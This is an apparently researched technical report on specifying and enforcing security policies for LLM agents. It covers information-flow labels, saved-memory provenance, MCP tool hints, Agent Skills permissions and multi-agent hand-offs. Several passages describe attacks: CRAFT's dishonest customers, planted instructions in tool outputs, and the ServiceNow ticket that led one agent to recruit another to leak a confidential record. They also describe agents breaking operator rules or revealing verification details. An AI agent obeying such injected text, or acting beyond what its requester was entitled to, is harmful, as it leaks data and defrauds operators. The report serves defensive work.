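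Another remedy is to put outside content in a separate context. Wen and colleagues give each tool call to a worker agent that returns only values in a format fixed in advance, so the main agent never sees the raw text. This isolation alone reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo to 2.19%, and further checks reduced it to 0.78%, with no loss of completed tasks. The remaining attacks show that a value in the right format can still do harm. For example, a worker might return a valid email address that belongs to an attacker.

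*When Tool Outputs Become Commands* presents SARA, a system that checks whether the user's request supports each action and its arguments, rather than restricting the whole run. Attacks succeeded at most 0.63% of the time in its four main tests, which covered AgentDojo and AgentDyn. But SARA relies on a model to interpret the request and the content, so it can't give the same guarantee as a fixed label check.

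Microsoft is also considering labeling messages separately and relaxing a label when the framework condenses old parts of the conversation. Relaxing a label is risky if the old text was untrusted, because an instruction in it can survive in the summary. Starting a new session is safer, as long as the agent doesn't carry over its old notes.

### Saved memory

Untrusted text usually gets from one session into another through notes the agent saves. Suppose an agent reads a supplier's website and saves a note that the supplier has a new bank account. A month later, the user asks it to pay the supplier. The agent's context contains only the user's request and the agent's own note, so the payment looks trustworthy unless the note is still labeled as untrusted.

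In Costa and colleagues' design, anything a tool writes to storage takes the combined label of the call, its arguments and any stored data the tool read. The note about the bank account is therefore untrusted when the agent saves it and remains untrusted when the agent loads it. If the specification requires a trusted account number, the agent cannot make the payment until someone confirms the number.

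The label showing a note's origin has to be stored with the note. SARA, for example, clears its records when a task ends, so it can't carry a note's origin into the next task by itself. It treats all tool output as untrusted, and within a task it doesn't let a value gain authority by appearing repeatedly. This rule about repetition is also useful for memory, because an agent may copy a false detail into several notes, and the copies aren't independent evidence.

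Labelled memory can also restrict every session, because if an agent loads all its notes at the start and one of them is untrusted, its context is untrusted before it does anything. Developers can keep notes based only on the user's words in a separate store, and load the others as hidden variables when the agent needs them. Confidentiality labels also have to persist between sessions, or a private detail from one session could appear in a public message in the next.

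*PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats anything from a memory record as untrusted and records the origin of each argument separately, so an untrusted note doesn't affect the label of a recipient the user typed. Across eight benchmarks, it had the lowest attack success rate in 62 of 79 comparisons. Most of the improvement came from checking each call's effects against the user's request, which suggests that tracking origins works best alongside rules about what the user has authorised.

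### Which designs are in products?

By late 2026, Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub had put several of these ideas into products. One of these products is GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect agents to tools.

| Product | What it does with outside content | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Labels content, checks tool calls, and can hide text behind a quarantined model | Experimental; Python only |
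| GitHub MCP server | Adds labels to the issues and files it returns | Optional; another program has to enforce the labels |
| GitHub Copilot CLI, a coding agent | Keeps one label for the whole context and checks selected GitHub tools | Experimental; doesn't cover other MCP servers |
| GitHub Agentic Workflows | Removes content below a chosen trust level before the agent sees it | Tracks private data but doesn't yet prevent leaks |

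None of the four uses CaMeL's fixed plans. Microsoft has also released a gateway that adds labels to tools from other suppliers, but someone has to write a labelling function and choose a policy for each tool.

GitHub Agentic Workflows filters content by its author and by whether a maintainer has approved it. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* explains that an agent that reviews code can see only changes that maintainers have already merged, while one that sorts issues can also read posts from people who have contributed before. Maintainers can raise the trust level of a single comment with a label or, if the project allows it, a thumbs-up. Because the filter keeps low-trust text out of the context, that text can't restrict the rest of the run. The filter helps least when an agent's job is to read messages from strangers.

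GitHub's MCP server also labels content in private projects as trusted, and Agentic Workflows treats every item in those projects as approved. This assumption would be wrong for the company tracker that imported support tickets from the public, because an attacker's ticket would be labeled trusted and pass any integrity check that relied on the label.

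## When does user input call for a specification?

Label-based checks usually treat the user's request as trusted, which is why Alex could send the sales figures to someone new. An airline can't trust its customers in the same way, because some want refunds they aren't owed, and a caller who claims to be a customer may be someone else. The operator needs to know who loses if the agent does what the user asks, and whether the user has proved who they are.

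### Owner, customer or stranger

Someone who runs a personal assistant on their own files and accounts bears most of the risk, and Hong and colleagues note that such a person may accept it. If the owner asks the agent to delete a folder, it probably should. A specification can still protect the owner from the agent's mistakes and from instructions in outside content, but there is little reason to restrict the owner's requests unless they would harm other people.

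A customer's interests differ from the operator's. *AI Agents Security*, a blog post for software developers, compares two frauds. If a caller persuades a grandmother to pay a fake bail demand, she loses money but her bank doesn't. The bank has a much bigger problem if the same trick works on one of its tellers. A company's customer-service agent is in the teller's position.

The post recommends giving the agent only the access that the customer already has. If a customer talks the agent into looking up a neighbour's orders, the lookup fails because the agent can't access them. But the agent still acts through the shop's ordinary interface, so that interface has to enforce the business rules. In the post's example, the function that adds items to the cart has to stop a customer under 18 from buying alcohol. A shop whose website already makes these checks may need to add little. The danger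 is greater when a developer gives the agent tools built for staff, which may rely on a trained employee having already checked the request.

Employees can also be customers in this sense. A commenter on the post worries about agents that act for a bank representative or an HR department, because their access is so broad. If such an agent does something wrong, the employer bears most of the loss, so it has the same reason to set limits.

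A stranger is a user whose identity nobody has verified. When the user is a stranger, the real account holder may bear the loss and isn't in the conversation to object.

A message from a customer or a stranger is an untrusted source, so an agent that reads only the conversation and the company's own database may still need rules about refunds and account changes.

### Customers who want what the rules forbid

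In *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) tested this situation with CRAFT, a system of LLMs that plays a dishonest customer. It reads the company's policy, plans a false story and leaves out facts that would get the request refused. For example, a customer whose ticket doesn't qualify for cancellation might falsely claim to have bought insurance. On 20 airline tasks, CRAFT got the agent to take a forbidden action in 70% of attempts. Simulated customers who asked for the same things without a strategy succeeded in 42.5%, and a well-known general jailbreak succeeded in 35%.

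Those agents used GPT-4o and other models of its time. In *PolicyGuard*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) tested newer models four times on each of 24 airline tasks where the agent should refuse. Claude Sonnet 4.6 behaved correctly in all four runs on 96% of the tasks, while GPT 5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each did so on 75%. Lies from the customer made little difference to GPT 5.4's score, which stayed at 75% when the customer falsely claimed a supervisor's approval and fell to 71% when the customer falsely claimed to have passed an identity check. These lies were much simpler than CRAFT's. Even without them, GPT 5.4 failed at least once on a quarter of the tasks.

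Customers can also get their way by insisting. *VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven voice agents for a fictional bank using simulated callers. The bank's policy requires the agent to offer to freeze a lost card before replacing it. When the caller demanded a replacement without a freeze, the agents handled only 1 of 33 calls correctly.

### Cancelling a ticket

Many lies of this kind fail if a program looks up the facts. Before an airline agent cancels a ticket, the operator may want answers to three questions:

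| Question | Where the answer comes from |
|---|---|
| Does this customer own the ticket? | The airline's database and the customer's login |
| Has any part of the flight already been flown? | The airline's database |
| Does the customer's reason qualify? | Often only the customer |

In Hong and colleagues' airline benchmark, the `cancel_ticket` tool originally takes one argument, `ticket_id`. The program can use it to look up the ticket's owner and whether the flight has flown, but it can't check whether the owner is the person asking, because the call doesn't identify that person. Hong and colleagues therefore add a `user_id` argument so the program can check `user_id == ticket.user`. They had to add arguments to 6 of the 16 airline tools for checks like this.

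In their experiment, the model fills in `user_id`. A customer might persuade it to enter the ticket owner's ID. The two values would then match, and the program would cancel a stranger's ticket. The remedy, as with OpenAI's refund tool, is for the application to supply the value, here from the customer's login. LangChain's *How to pass run time values to tools*, a guide for developers, likewise warns that letting the model control the user ID "may lead to a security risk".

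The customer's reason for cancelling is harder to check. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes airline rules that extract the stated reason from the conversation, and retail rules that depend on the state of the company's systems. A program can apply both kinds consistently, but a customer can lie about being ill, so the operator has to ask for evidence or accept some false claims.

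### How many rules can code enforce?

Hong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University wanted to know how many of an agent's rules are like the ownership check. They started with the review of 80 benchmarks, 61% of which stated no requirements. A search had found 553 candidate papers, which they narrowed down with keyword filters, an LLM and manual inspection.

Some of the benchmarks test rules that the agent has no way of knowing. One requires the agent to refuse a user's request to forge a passport, but the agent is never told that safety comes before obedience. Another requires it to answer one question about whether a sales lead is qualified and reject an almost identical one as a privacy violation, though no single rule fits both.

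Hong and colleagues then studied the airline benchmark and one for an in-car voice assistant, two of the five benchmarks that have verifiable rules for an agent with a narrow job. They added a third, for an assistant that works with medical records. This benchmark had no security policy, so they had LLMs write one, partly through the hazard analysis that Doshi and colleagues used for the calendar agent.

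They then judged which requirements code could enforce:

| Benchmark | Requirements | Enforceable by code | Share of those that argument checks alone cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 51 | 42 (82%) | 81% |
| In-car assistant | 18 | 17 (94%) | 65% |
| Medical records | 57 | 34 (60%) | 47% |
| All three | 126 | 93 (74%) | About 66% |

Besides argument checks like the one on ownership, three simple methods raise the share of requirements covered from about 66% to 95%: fixed formats for the model's output, confirmation prompts that the application generates, and preset wording for replies. Only five requirements, all medical, need sequence rules or information-flow tracking.

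The 74% figure is a judgment about three policies, one of them not written by a human, so it may not hold for real companies. It also weights every requirement equally, although some matter far more than others. Hong and colleagues consider it a lower bound because other developers may find ways to enforce more.

Four kinds of requirement were beyond the reach of code:

- **Style:** A medical assistant must remain neutral and avoid giving medical judgments.
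- **No invented information:** The airline agent may state only what the user or its tools have provided.
- **Conversational procedure:** The airline agent must ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
- **Common sense:** The airline agent must decide whether a customer has explicitly asked for compensation.

Developers can sometimes redesign the system to enforce such a requirement, for example by giving each stage of a booking to a separate agent, which would fix the order of the questions. Invented information is harder to deal with, because a false statement involves no tool call that a program could block. Such statements can cost the operator money. Hong and colleagues cite a 2024 case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer its chatbot had misled.

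### What enforcement changed

In the last part of the study, Hong and colleagues ran agents on all three benchmarks, with and without enforcing the policy through checks in code. The model always had the full policy in its prompt. In the runs without enforcement, the checks recorded violations but let the calls through.

| Benchmark, model and tools | Runs with a violation, without enforcement | Task success without enforcement | Task success with enforcement | p-value for task success |
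|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% | 0.18 |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% | 1.00 |
| In-car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% | Below 0.01 |
| Medical, GPT-5, eight specific tools | 23% | 59% | 67% | Below 0.01 |
| Medical, GPT-5, general web requests | 39% | 64% | 67% | 0.27 |
| Medical, adversarial users, eight specific tools | 62% | Not measured | Not measured | None |
| Medical, adversarial users, general web requests | 78% | Not measured | Not measured | None |

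With enforcement, the violation rate was necessarily zero in every case because, as in the Soteria tests, the checks that counted violations also blocked them. It would have been zero even if the checks were wrong. The rate covers only the rules that the researchers implemented, which were 23 of 57 in the medical benchmark. They left out ten enforceable medical rules because writing them required expertise they didn't have, such as knowing the right dosage units for each medicine.

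The in-car benchmark provides some independent evidence. Enforcement raised the benchmark's own policy-following score from 0.83 to 0.97, though that score partly relies on an LLM judge.

The rates without enforcement may be somewhat too high. When a check needed an argument that the original tool lacked, the researchers rolled the agent back and asked it to repeat the call with that argument. If the agent couldn't supply it, they counted the run as unsafe, although the action itself may have been harmless. Both models are also much less capable than the best models of late 2026.

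The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if enforcement had no effect on task success. At the usual 0.05 threshold, the improvement is significant for the in-car assistant and for the medical agent with the same eight tools. The airline results aren't significant, and GPT-5's improvement there is one task out of 50. This doesn't suggest harm, but a test this small could miss a moderate loss.

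Hong and colleagues suggest that agents improved because, as with Soteria, a blocked call returns the reason and the model can try again.

For the adversarial test, an LLM wrote 391 tasks in which the user tries to get the agent to break a particular rule, and the researchers ran a random 50. Violations were much more common than in ordinary use. With no rules enforced, the agent broke a rule in 78% of these tasks when it used general web requests and in 62% when it had eight specific tools instead.

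### Rules that depend on the conversation

Kang and colleagues are less optimistic about checks in code. By their count, 29 of 43 airline requirements depend on the conversation or on earlier tool results. For example, an agent may book a flight only after the customer confirms the details. The booking call is the same whether or not the customer confirmed, so a check of the call alone will either allow unconfirmed bookings or block confirmed ones.

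They express the cost as a formula. Let p(H, A) be the probability that call A complies with the policy, given the history H. If a check estimates this probability from A alone, its expected squared error increases by at least

E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

This is the average amount by which the right answer varies between histories that lead to the same call. It is zero only if the history never changes the right answer for a given call.

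Kang and colleagues also tested ToolGuard, which checks calls with Python code that can't see the conversation. They measured the share of 50 airline tasks that an agent got right in all four runs:

| Model | No outside check | ToolGuard | PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% |

ToolGuard helped GPT 5.4 but made the other two models worse, mainly by blocking legitimate changes. On tasks where the agent was supposed to act, Sonnet's score fell from 50% to 19%.

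This seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' finding that enforcement doesn't reduce task success. The main difference is probably the information the checks receive. Hong and colleagues add the arguments a check needs and have the application ask for confirmation, so the check doesn't have to interpret what the customer said. Code can also keep a record of earlier tool results, as Soteria does. Code can therefore check many of the 29 requirements, but not if it sees only a single call.

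PolicyGuard, Kang and colleagues' own system, uses a separate LLM that reads the conversation before each call that changes data. With all three models, it got all 24 refusal tasks right in all four runs. When customers falsely claimed a supervisor's approval, it got 21 right in all four runs with GPT 5.4. A second model like this is useful for rules that code can't express, but code is still better for checking ownership and flight status.

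### Callers who haven't proved who they are

The ownership check works only if `user_id` belongs to the person asking. A website login usually confirms this, but on the phone the agent may have to verify it during the call.

In Meyer and colleagues' benchmark, a caller must give the last four digits of a card, a name, and the address or phone number on file. Until these match, the agent must reveal nothing. The agents were good at refusing to act and bad at keeping the details secret:

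| What the caller tried | Calls handled correctly |
|---|---|
| Claiming to be a branch manager | 33 of 33 |
| Claiming to be a bank employee | 32 of 33 |
| Claiming to have passed verification already | 29 of 33 |
| Asking which detail was wrong | 13 of 33 |
| Failing verification repeatedly | 11 of 33 |
| Asking for the name or address on file | 11 of 33 |

A fraudster who learns that the name was right and the phone number wrong has only one detail left to find. The agent can reveal this because the model looks up the account and compares the answers itself. A verification tool that takes the caller's answers and returns only "verified" or "not verified" would be safer. The model then can't reveal which detail was wrong, because it never receives that information. The specification should also limit the number of attempts and block every other account tool until verification succeeds.

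Meyer and colleagues work for the company that runs the testing platform, and a single LLM graded the calls. At least five of the eleven agents used GPT-4.1-mini, so better models might reveal less. But the gap between refusing and keeping secrets is large, and a developer who tested only whether the agent refuses to act would miss that it reveals secrets.

### The Instagram account takeovers

In spring 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts through an AI support tool for locked-out users. According to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, users could ask the tool to email a password reset link, but a bug in "a separate code path" kept the system from checking that the email address belonged to the account. The system therefore sent links to addresses the attackers supplied. The attackers could then reset the password, and log in if the owner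 hadn't turned on two-factor authentication.

Meta discovered the problem on 31 May and disabled the tool the same day. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked by abusing its AI chatbot* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that the first attacks took place around 17 April, according to a filing in Maine. SecurityWeek's *Meta says 20000 Instagram accounts hacked via AI tool abuse* gives the filing's total as 20,225 people. This is an upper limit because some of them may have reset their own passwords. *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) reports from internal documents that the attacks affected about 34,000 accounts and breached 20,000 of them.

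Early reports described attackers tricking the chatbot. Krebs on Security (2026) recounts a video, released by the attackers, in which the bot appears to link a new email address to an account just because someone asks. Meta says that the tool "functioned as intended" and that the AI agent wasn't at fault. Meta has an interest in saying so, and it isn't clear from the public evidence whether the model also made a mistake. Either way, the check was missing, and Meta says it will fix this before relaunching the tool.

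The check only has to compare the address in the request with those on the account. With it in place, an attacker would not have received a link, whatever they had persuaded the model to believe. The bug apparently went unnoticed for about six weeks, although a single test with an unregistered address would probably have exposed it.

A strict comparison would also reject genuine users who have lost access to their old email address. The specification has to name another proof of identity for them, such as the second factor that kept the attackers out of some accounts.

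## What must be specified for third-party tools and APIs?

Suppose the airline connects its support agent to an outside weather service, so that the agent can tell customers whether a storm might delay their flight. The service only returns forecasts, but another company runs it, and that company (or anyone who breaks into its systems) can affect the agent through three channels:

- **The description:** The model reads the tool's name, description and parameters when it chooses a tool, and any of them can contain a planted instruction.
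- **The arguments:** Whatever the model puts into the call leaves the airline.
- **The result:** The forecast enters the model's context, along with any other text the service returns.

The service may also change after the airline has approved it. A rule for one channel does little to secure the others. For example, a strict limit on arguments protects passengers' names but doesn't stop an instruction in the forecast from reaching the agent.

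### Descriptions written by outsiders

Li, Mallick and colleagues, in *ACE*, found two more defences that, like FIDES and CaMeL, rely on honest tool descriptions. In one of them, IsolateGPT, they used a malicious app's description to manipulate the plan. Their own design keeps descriptions away from the planner:

1. A planner that sees only the user's request writes a plan in generic steps, such as "read a file" and "send an email".
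2. The system matches each step to an installed app.
3. A program checks the whole plan against rules about which data may reach which app.
4. The apps run, isolated from one another.

An app's description can't add a step to this plan, though a malicious app with a good enough description could presumably still be chosen for an existing step. ACE stopped every attack in two standard injection benchmarks and completed over 80% of tasks in a tool-use test. Like CaMeL, it will probably do worse when the next step depends on what the agent finds.

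A developer who uses only a few outside tools can save effort by writing the tool descriptions in-house and never showing the model the vendor's text.

### What an MCP server can declare

A tool that an agent reaches through MCP comes with a declaration, which contains the usual interface description and sometimes a schema for the results. The server can also add four hints about how the tool behaves:

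| Hint | Question it answers | Default if the server omits it |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | Does the tool leave everything unchanged? | No |
| `destructiveHint` | Could its changes destroy something? | Yes |
| `idempotentHint` | Is it safe to repeat the same call? | No |
| `openWorldHint` | Does it deal with outside parties? | Yes |

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) requires clients to treat a server's hints about how its tools behave as untrusted unless the server is trusted. This is because a server can claim that a tool is read-only and then delete the user's files, as a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026) points out. The reference for the official C# library goes further and tells clients never to base decisions about tool use on an untrusted server's hints. The current version of the protocol dates from July 2026, and the next is planned for March 2027.

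Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked during its design how a client could use a hint it can't trust. Part of the answer is that a false warning does much less harm than a false reassurance. If an untrusted server wrongly labels a tool destructive, the user sees an unnecessary prompt, but if it wrongly labels the tool read-only, the user may see no prompt. A client can therefore use such hints to add checks, but not to remove them.

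Many servers ship without hints, and clients vary in how strictly they apply the cautious defaults. Most clients also trust any installed server, so they treat one from the open internet the same as a company's own. The Model Context Protocol post advises anyone who needs a guarantee to use network controls or a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what the tool can reach.

The protocol's other security duties have a similar weakness, because the strictest ones fall on servers, whose workings the developer usually can't inspect. Servers *must* validate inputs, control access and sanitise outputs. Clients *should*, but don't have to, ask the user to confirm sensitive operations, show the arguments before sending them and validate the results.

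### Required labels and who could vouch for them

Because the hints are optional, an enforcement point often lacks the information it needs. Doshi and colleagues propose that every MCP server should have to declare at least three labels:

- **Capability:** whether the tool can read, write or execute
- **Confidentiality:** whether the data is sensitive
- **Trust level:** whether someone has verified the output

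An enforcement point could then block private data from reaching any tool labeled `external_write`. If a server labels a field "unsure" for personal information, the enforcement point could ask the user.

Even if every tool had to have labels, some labels could be false. Doshi and colleagues think a company can probably trust the labels on its own tools. For outside tools, it could accept tools only from trusted vendors or require someone to certify the labels before integration. An open market, where agents might even find their own tools, would need further ways to establish trust. Doshi and colleagues suggest that some labels may eventually be checked against a tool's code.

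MCP doesn't yet have such labels. Staff at GitHub and OpenAI have proposed trust and sensitivity annotations, but the proposal was still a draft in the spring of 2026, and Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) doesn't list it among the July additions.

### Vetting a tool before use

*ToolGuardian* (July 2026) tests how much a developer can learn by examining a tool. Its system collects up to four kinds of evidence and turns them into facts, such as "this tool reads database records". It then applies fixed logical rules to reject the tool, admit it with restrictions or a warning, or admit it fully.

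The test used 16 tools, of which 8 were malicious variants of real open-source ones. The variants kept the original descriptions and still did the advertised job, but they also did things like sending database records to an outside address or deleting items from a project. Each row of the table adds one kind of evidence to those above it:

| Evidence | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected | Accuracy |
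|---|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 50% |
| Operating-system calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 81% |
| Effects in a test run with simulated services | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 88% |
| Source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 81% |

Given only descriptions, the rules did no better than chance, which is unsurprising because the malicious tools had kept honest descriptions. With source code, the rules caught one more malicious tool but also rejected harmless tools with powerful functions, such as a terminal controller, which has to run programs to be useful.

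Even at their best accuracy, the rules failed to reject two malicious tools. They gave those two restrictions or a warning, but they also restricted all eight harmless tools, so a restriction did not indicate that a tool was malicious. The sample is also so small that one different verdict would change the accuracy by about six percentage points.

Most of this evidence isn't available for the airline's weather service. The service runs on the provider's computers, so the airline can't trace the service's operating-system calls or read its source code. The airline can read the service's description and responses, but it can't see what the provider does with the data it receives.

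### Two safe tools, one unsafe sequence

The system in *ToolGuardian* also checks each call at run time against what the current task permits. In one example, an agent has two tools that pass vetting. One queries a database and can't send anything out, and the other updates a project on GitHub and can't access private records. The task also permits each call. But if the agent queries the database and then updates the project, it may copy private records to an outside service.

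Neither tool's declaration could have revealed this. The Model Context Protocol post makes the same point about an email search tool, whose risk depends on which other tools the agent has. Users routinely combine tools from several servers, and the author of one server doesn't know what the others do.

The run-time rule blocks an external update after a sensitive read, unless the task has an explicit exception. It checks only the order of the calls, so it would also block an update that contained none of the records that were read. Confidentiality labels that follow the data can be more precise if the developer keeps the records out of the model's context.

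Rules like this work best when they refer to categories of tool. An agent with 20 tools has 190 possible pairs, too many for most developers to review. If the specification records whether each tool supplies private data, supplies untrusted text or can send data out, one rule covers every pair, including pairs with tools added later.

The run-time rules gave the right answer in all 20 test scenarios, 12 with a single call and 8 with several steps. *ToolGuardian* acknowledges that the scenarios and rules were designed together, so the perfect score mostly shows that the code does what its designers intended. The results with parts removed are more useful. A version in ordinary code also scored 20 out of 20, but without its rules about combinations it allowed four harmful sequences, though it still got every single-call scenario right. An LLM given the same facts without explicit rules wrongly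 blocked four scenarios and wrongly allowed one.

### Data out, text back

WebMCP, which Chrome has offered as a trial since version 149, lets a website provide tools to an agent in the user's browser. The agent may be logged in to the user's accounts, so a bad tool could do a lot of damage.

Chrome for Developers (2026) warns about two attacks. In a malicious manifest, the site hides instructions in a tool's name, parameters or description. Contaminated outputs can come from an honest site, when its tool returns text that somebody else wrote, such as a user comment. The guidance recommends some measures that ordinary code can enforce:

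- Let the agent contact only the sites relevant to the user's task.
- Reject any tool result above a set size, because a longer text gives an attacker more room.
- Ask the user to confirm actions.

Other measures rely on a model. The agent's software can put markers around outside text, or encode it in Base64 (a way of writing data as plain characters, which makes the text about a third longer), and instruct the model to treat it only as data. A second model can check that each call fits the user's request and includes personal information only when the tool needs it. These measures make attacks less likely to succeed but can't prevent all of them.

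For a known tool, code can do much of the second model's work. The weather service needs an airport and a date, so the specification can forbid sending anything else. If the vendor later adds a parameter for a summary of the conversation, the enforcement point will block any call that fills it in.

Under the guidance, developers should assume that a tool changes state unless its description or `readOnlyHint` clearly indicates otherwise. This exception is too lenient because a malicious site writes both and can therefore exempt its own tools. MCP's rule about untrusted servers is safer.

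Chrome for Developers advises websites to set `untrustedContentHint` on tools that return outside content and `consequentialHint` on tools that take actions such as booking travel or transferring money. An agent can safely act on either hint because doing so makes it more careful, but a missing hint doesn't mean that a tool is safe. The same page notes that even a read-only tool can reveal information about a user, such as their favourite products, and advises sites to share such a tool only with sites they would give the data to directly.

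Checking the format of a result helps, but not if the format allows free text. In one of MCP's examples, a weather tool returns temperature and humidity as numbers and the conditions as text. A response could fit that schema and still contain an instruction in place of a word like "cloudy". The airline could prevent this by accepting only conditions from a fixed list.

### Permission fields in Agent Skills

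An Agent Skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts, that teaches an agent how to do a particular job. Anthropic introduced the format in October 2025, and several dozen products have adopted it. A skill can name the tools it may use in an optional field called `allowed-tools`. This field resembles a small security specification, but *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the standard doesn't define what software must do with it. Claude Code applies the field, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building agents, doesn't read it. A company could therefore approve a skill in Claude Code because of its narrow permissions, then run it in an application that ignores them.

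A user approves a skill once, for all future sessions. The approval applies to the skill's identity rather than to a particular version of its files, so it still holds if someone later changes them. The model may not detect a malicious script either, because it receives the script's output but not its code. Researchers demonstrated this with a skill described as an image-to-GIF converter that also installed ransomware.

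These weaknesses matter in practice. In July 2026, malicious skills from one campaign were installed more than 1.7 million times and collected login credentials from developers' machines. The number of victims may be much smaller, since one person can install a skill many times. The hosting platforms removed the skills within twelve hours of hearing about them, but that didn't remove copies already installed.

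A developer can treat `allowed-tools` as the skill author's request and enforce a separate list of permitted tools in the application's own code. The application can also store a cryptographic hash of the approved files, a short value that changes if the files do, and refuse to load the skill if the hash no longer matches.

### Changes after approval

A tool can become unsafe even if nobody intends harm. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (Kim and Kang, 2026) compares two releases of GitHub's MCP server. When a call to create a repository gives only a name, version 1.4 makes the repository private and version 1.3 makes it public. Suppose the model chooses the call after reading version 1.4's description, and an administrator rolls the server back to version 1.3 while the call is waiting for approval. The call then creates a public repository, although neither its text nor the approval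 has changed.

Comparing tool descriptions won't always reveal a difference in behavior. One release of DBHub, a database tool, ran a call that changed a database even in read-only mode. A later release with the same description rejected that call.

The usual remedy is to pin the version, so that a call can run only on the release the developer approved. Kim and Kang tested this on six pending calls to create private repositories. After a version change, three would still create private repositories, but the other three would create public ones. Pinning blocked all six calls, while approving the new release as a whole allowed all six. Their own system, which analyses what each call would do in the new release, completed only the three that would create private repositories.

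That system needs the source code and a reviewed analysis for each tool, which is a lot of work to avoid repeating a few calls. For most developers, pinning is probably good enough. Requiring the model to state every security-relevant argument would also help, since both versions created a private repository when the call explicitly specified one.

A developer can't pin software that runs on someone else's computers. MCP allows a server's list of tools to change, and the server should notify clients that have asked for such notices. These notices don't cover changes to the code behind the tools, and the protocol's version number doesn't identify a tool's release. The airline can save the approved description and schema, suspend the weather tool if either changes, and regularly send test requests with known answers. It still needs other limits that hold however the service behaves.

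### A minimum specification for one outside API

None of these sources sets out a complete minimum, but their advice supports five rules for the airline's weather service:

| Item | Rule | Closest published advice |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | The tool may contact only the provider's forecast address. | Chrome for Developers |
| Arguments | The call contains one airport code and one date, and nothing else. | Chrome for Developers |
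| Result | The enforcement point labels the forecast untrusted and public, and rejects unexpected fields or text. | Doshi and colleagues; Model Context Protocol |
| Version | The tool stops working if its description, schema or stated version differs from the approved one. | Kim and Kang |
| Credentials | The access key can only read forecasts, and the application sends it only to this provider. | Model Context Protocol |

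The destination rule has to apply to network traffic as well as tool calls. If the airline runs the provider's software on its own machines, the enforcement point checks only the harmless request for a forecast, not what the software then sends elsewhere. A firewall or sandbox can block that traffic.

Even an airport code can leak a little information if an attacker controls which airports the model asks about. The application can prevent this by taking the airport and date from the customer's booking, just as it takes the customer's ID from the login.

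The July version of MCP forbids clients from using credentials issued by one authorization server with another. This helps keep one provider from obtaining credentials for another's service, but it doesn't limit what the credentials can be used to do. One of the malicious tools in *ToolGuardian* used its stored GitHub credentials to make requests that nobody had authorized. Credentials limited to one project would have reduced the possible damage.

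A provider that obeys all five rules can still return a false forecast. That hardly matters if the agent only passes the forecast on to a customer. But if the airline waives its cancellation fee in bad weather, a false storm warning could cost it money, so the waiver needs its own rule, such as requiring confirmation from a second weather service.

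## When one agent acts on another's output, who has authorised the action?

The airline might divide its work between two agents, one that talks to customers and checks the weather and another that can waive fees and cancel tickets. Suppose a customer falsely tells the first agent that a supervisor has approved a free cancellation. The first agent summarises the conversation for the second as "fee waiver approved, please cancel". The second agent receives a request from inside the company, with nothing to show that the approval was only the customer's claim.

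The first agent had no authority to waive the fee, and the second never saw the customer's original message. The hand-off (the passing of a task, message or result from one agent to another) made the customer's text look like an instruction from the first agent.

Models can also carry out a harmful request from another agent after refusing the same request from a user or a retrieved document. *The Dark Side of LLMs* (Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues, 2025) reports this failure in all 18 models tested. Those models are now old, but hand-offs have also caused problems in a real product.

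### How a support ticket borrowed an administrator's access

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal requests. In November 2025, The Hacker News (2025) reported a weakness in its agents that the security company AppOmni had found. AppOmni's test went as follows:

1. A user who could create tickets, but not read other people's, wrote one that contained a planted instruction.
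2. An administrator asked an agent to categorise the ticket, a job that needed only reading and summarising.
3. The agent followed the instruction and recruited a second agent, which could read and change records.
4. The second agent copied a confidential ticket into the user's own ticket, where the user could read it.

ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. By default, the software put agents from the same chat channel in one team and let them find each other. ServiceNow told AppOmni that it intended this behaviour, and clarified its documentation. AppOmni, which sells a monitoring product for such agents, recommends that people supervise powerful tools and that companies put agents with different jobs in separate teams.

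The agents ran with the permissions of the administrator who had started the session. The administrator was entitled to read the confidential ticket, so an ordinary access check would have passed. But the request for the ticket came from someone else, who wasn't entitled to read it.

### Sending, authorising and executing

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, separate three roles that are easy to confuse. In their example, an agent receives a message saying that a $100 expense has been approved, although the company's records say otherwise:

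| Role | What the specification must state | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Communication | Who may deliver messages to whom | One agent forwards the claim |
| Authorisation | Whose approval the action needs | Any two of three designated signers |
| Execution | Who may request the action, and what checks the request | Another agent requests payment, and the payment tool checks the signatures |

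The agent that forwards the claim and the agent that requests payment may both lack the right to approve it. The payment request has no effect unless the tool accepts the proof. A valid proof must apply to this particular expense and action, be recent, and carry enough signatures from different signers.

Zhu and colleagues measure the strength of an approval rule by its authority cut, the smallest number of signers an attacker has to compromise to produce a valid proof of a false claim:

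κ(x) = min |Q|, over all groups Q that may authorise action x

The cut is 1 if one signature is enough and 2 if the rule requires any two of three. These values assume that the signers are independent and that an honest signer never endorses a false claim. LLM agents may not meet either assumption. If two signing agents read the same poisoned document, one attack could get both signatures.

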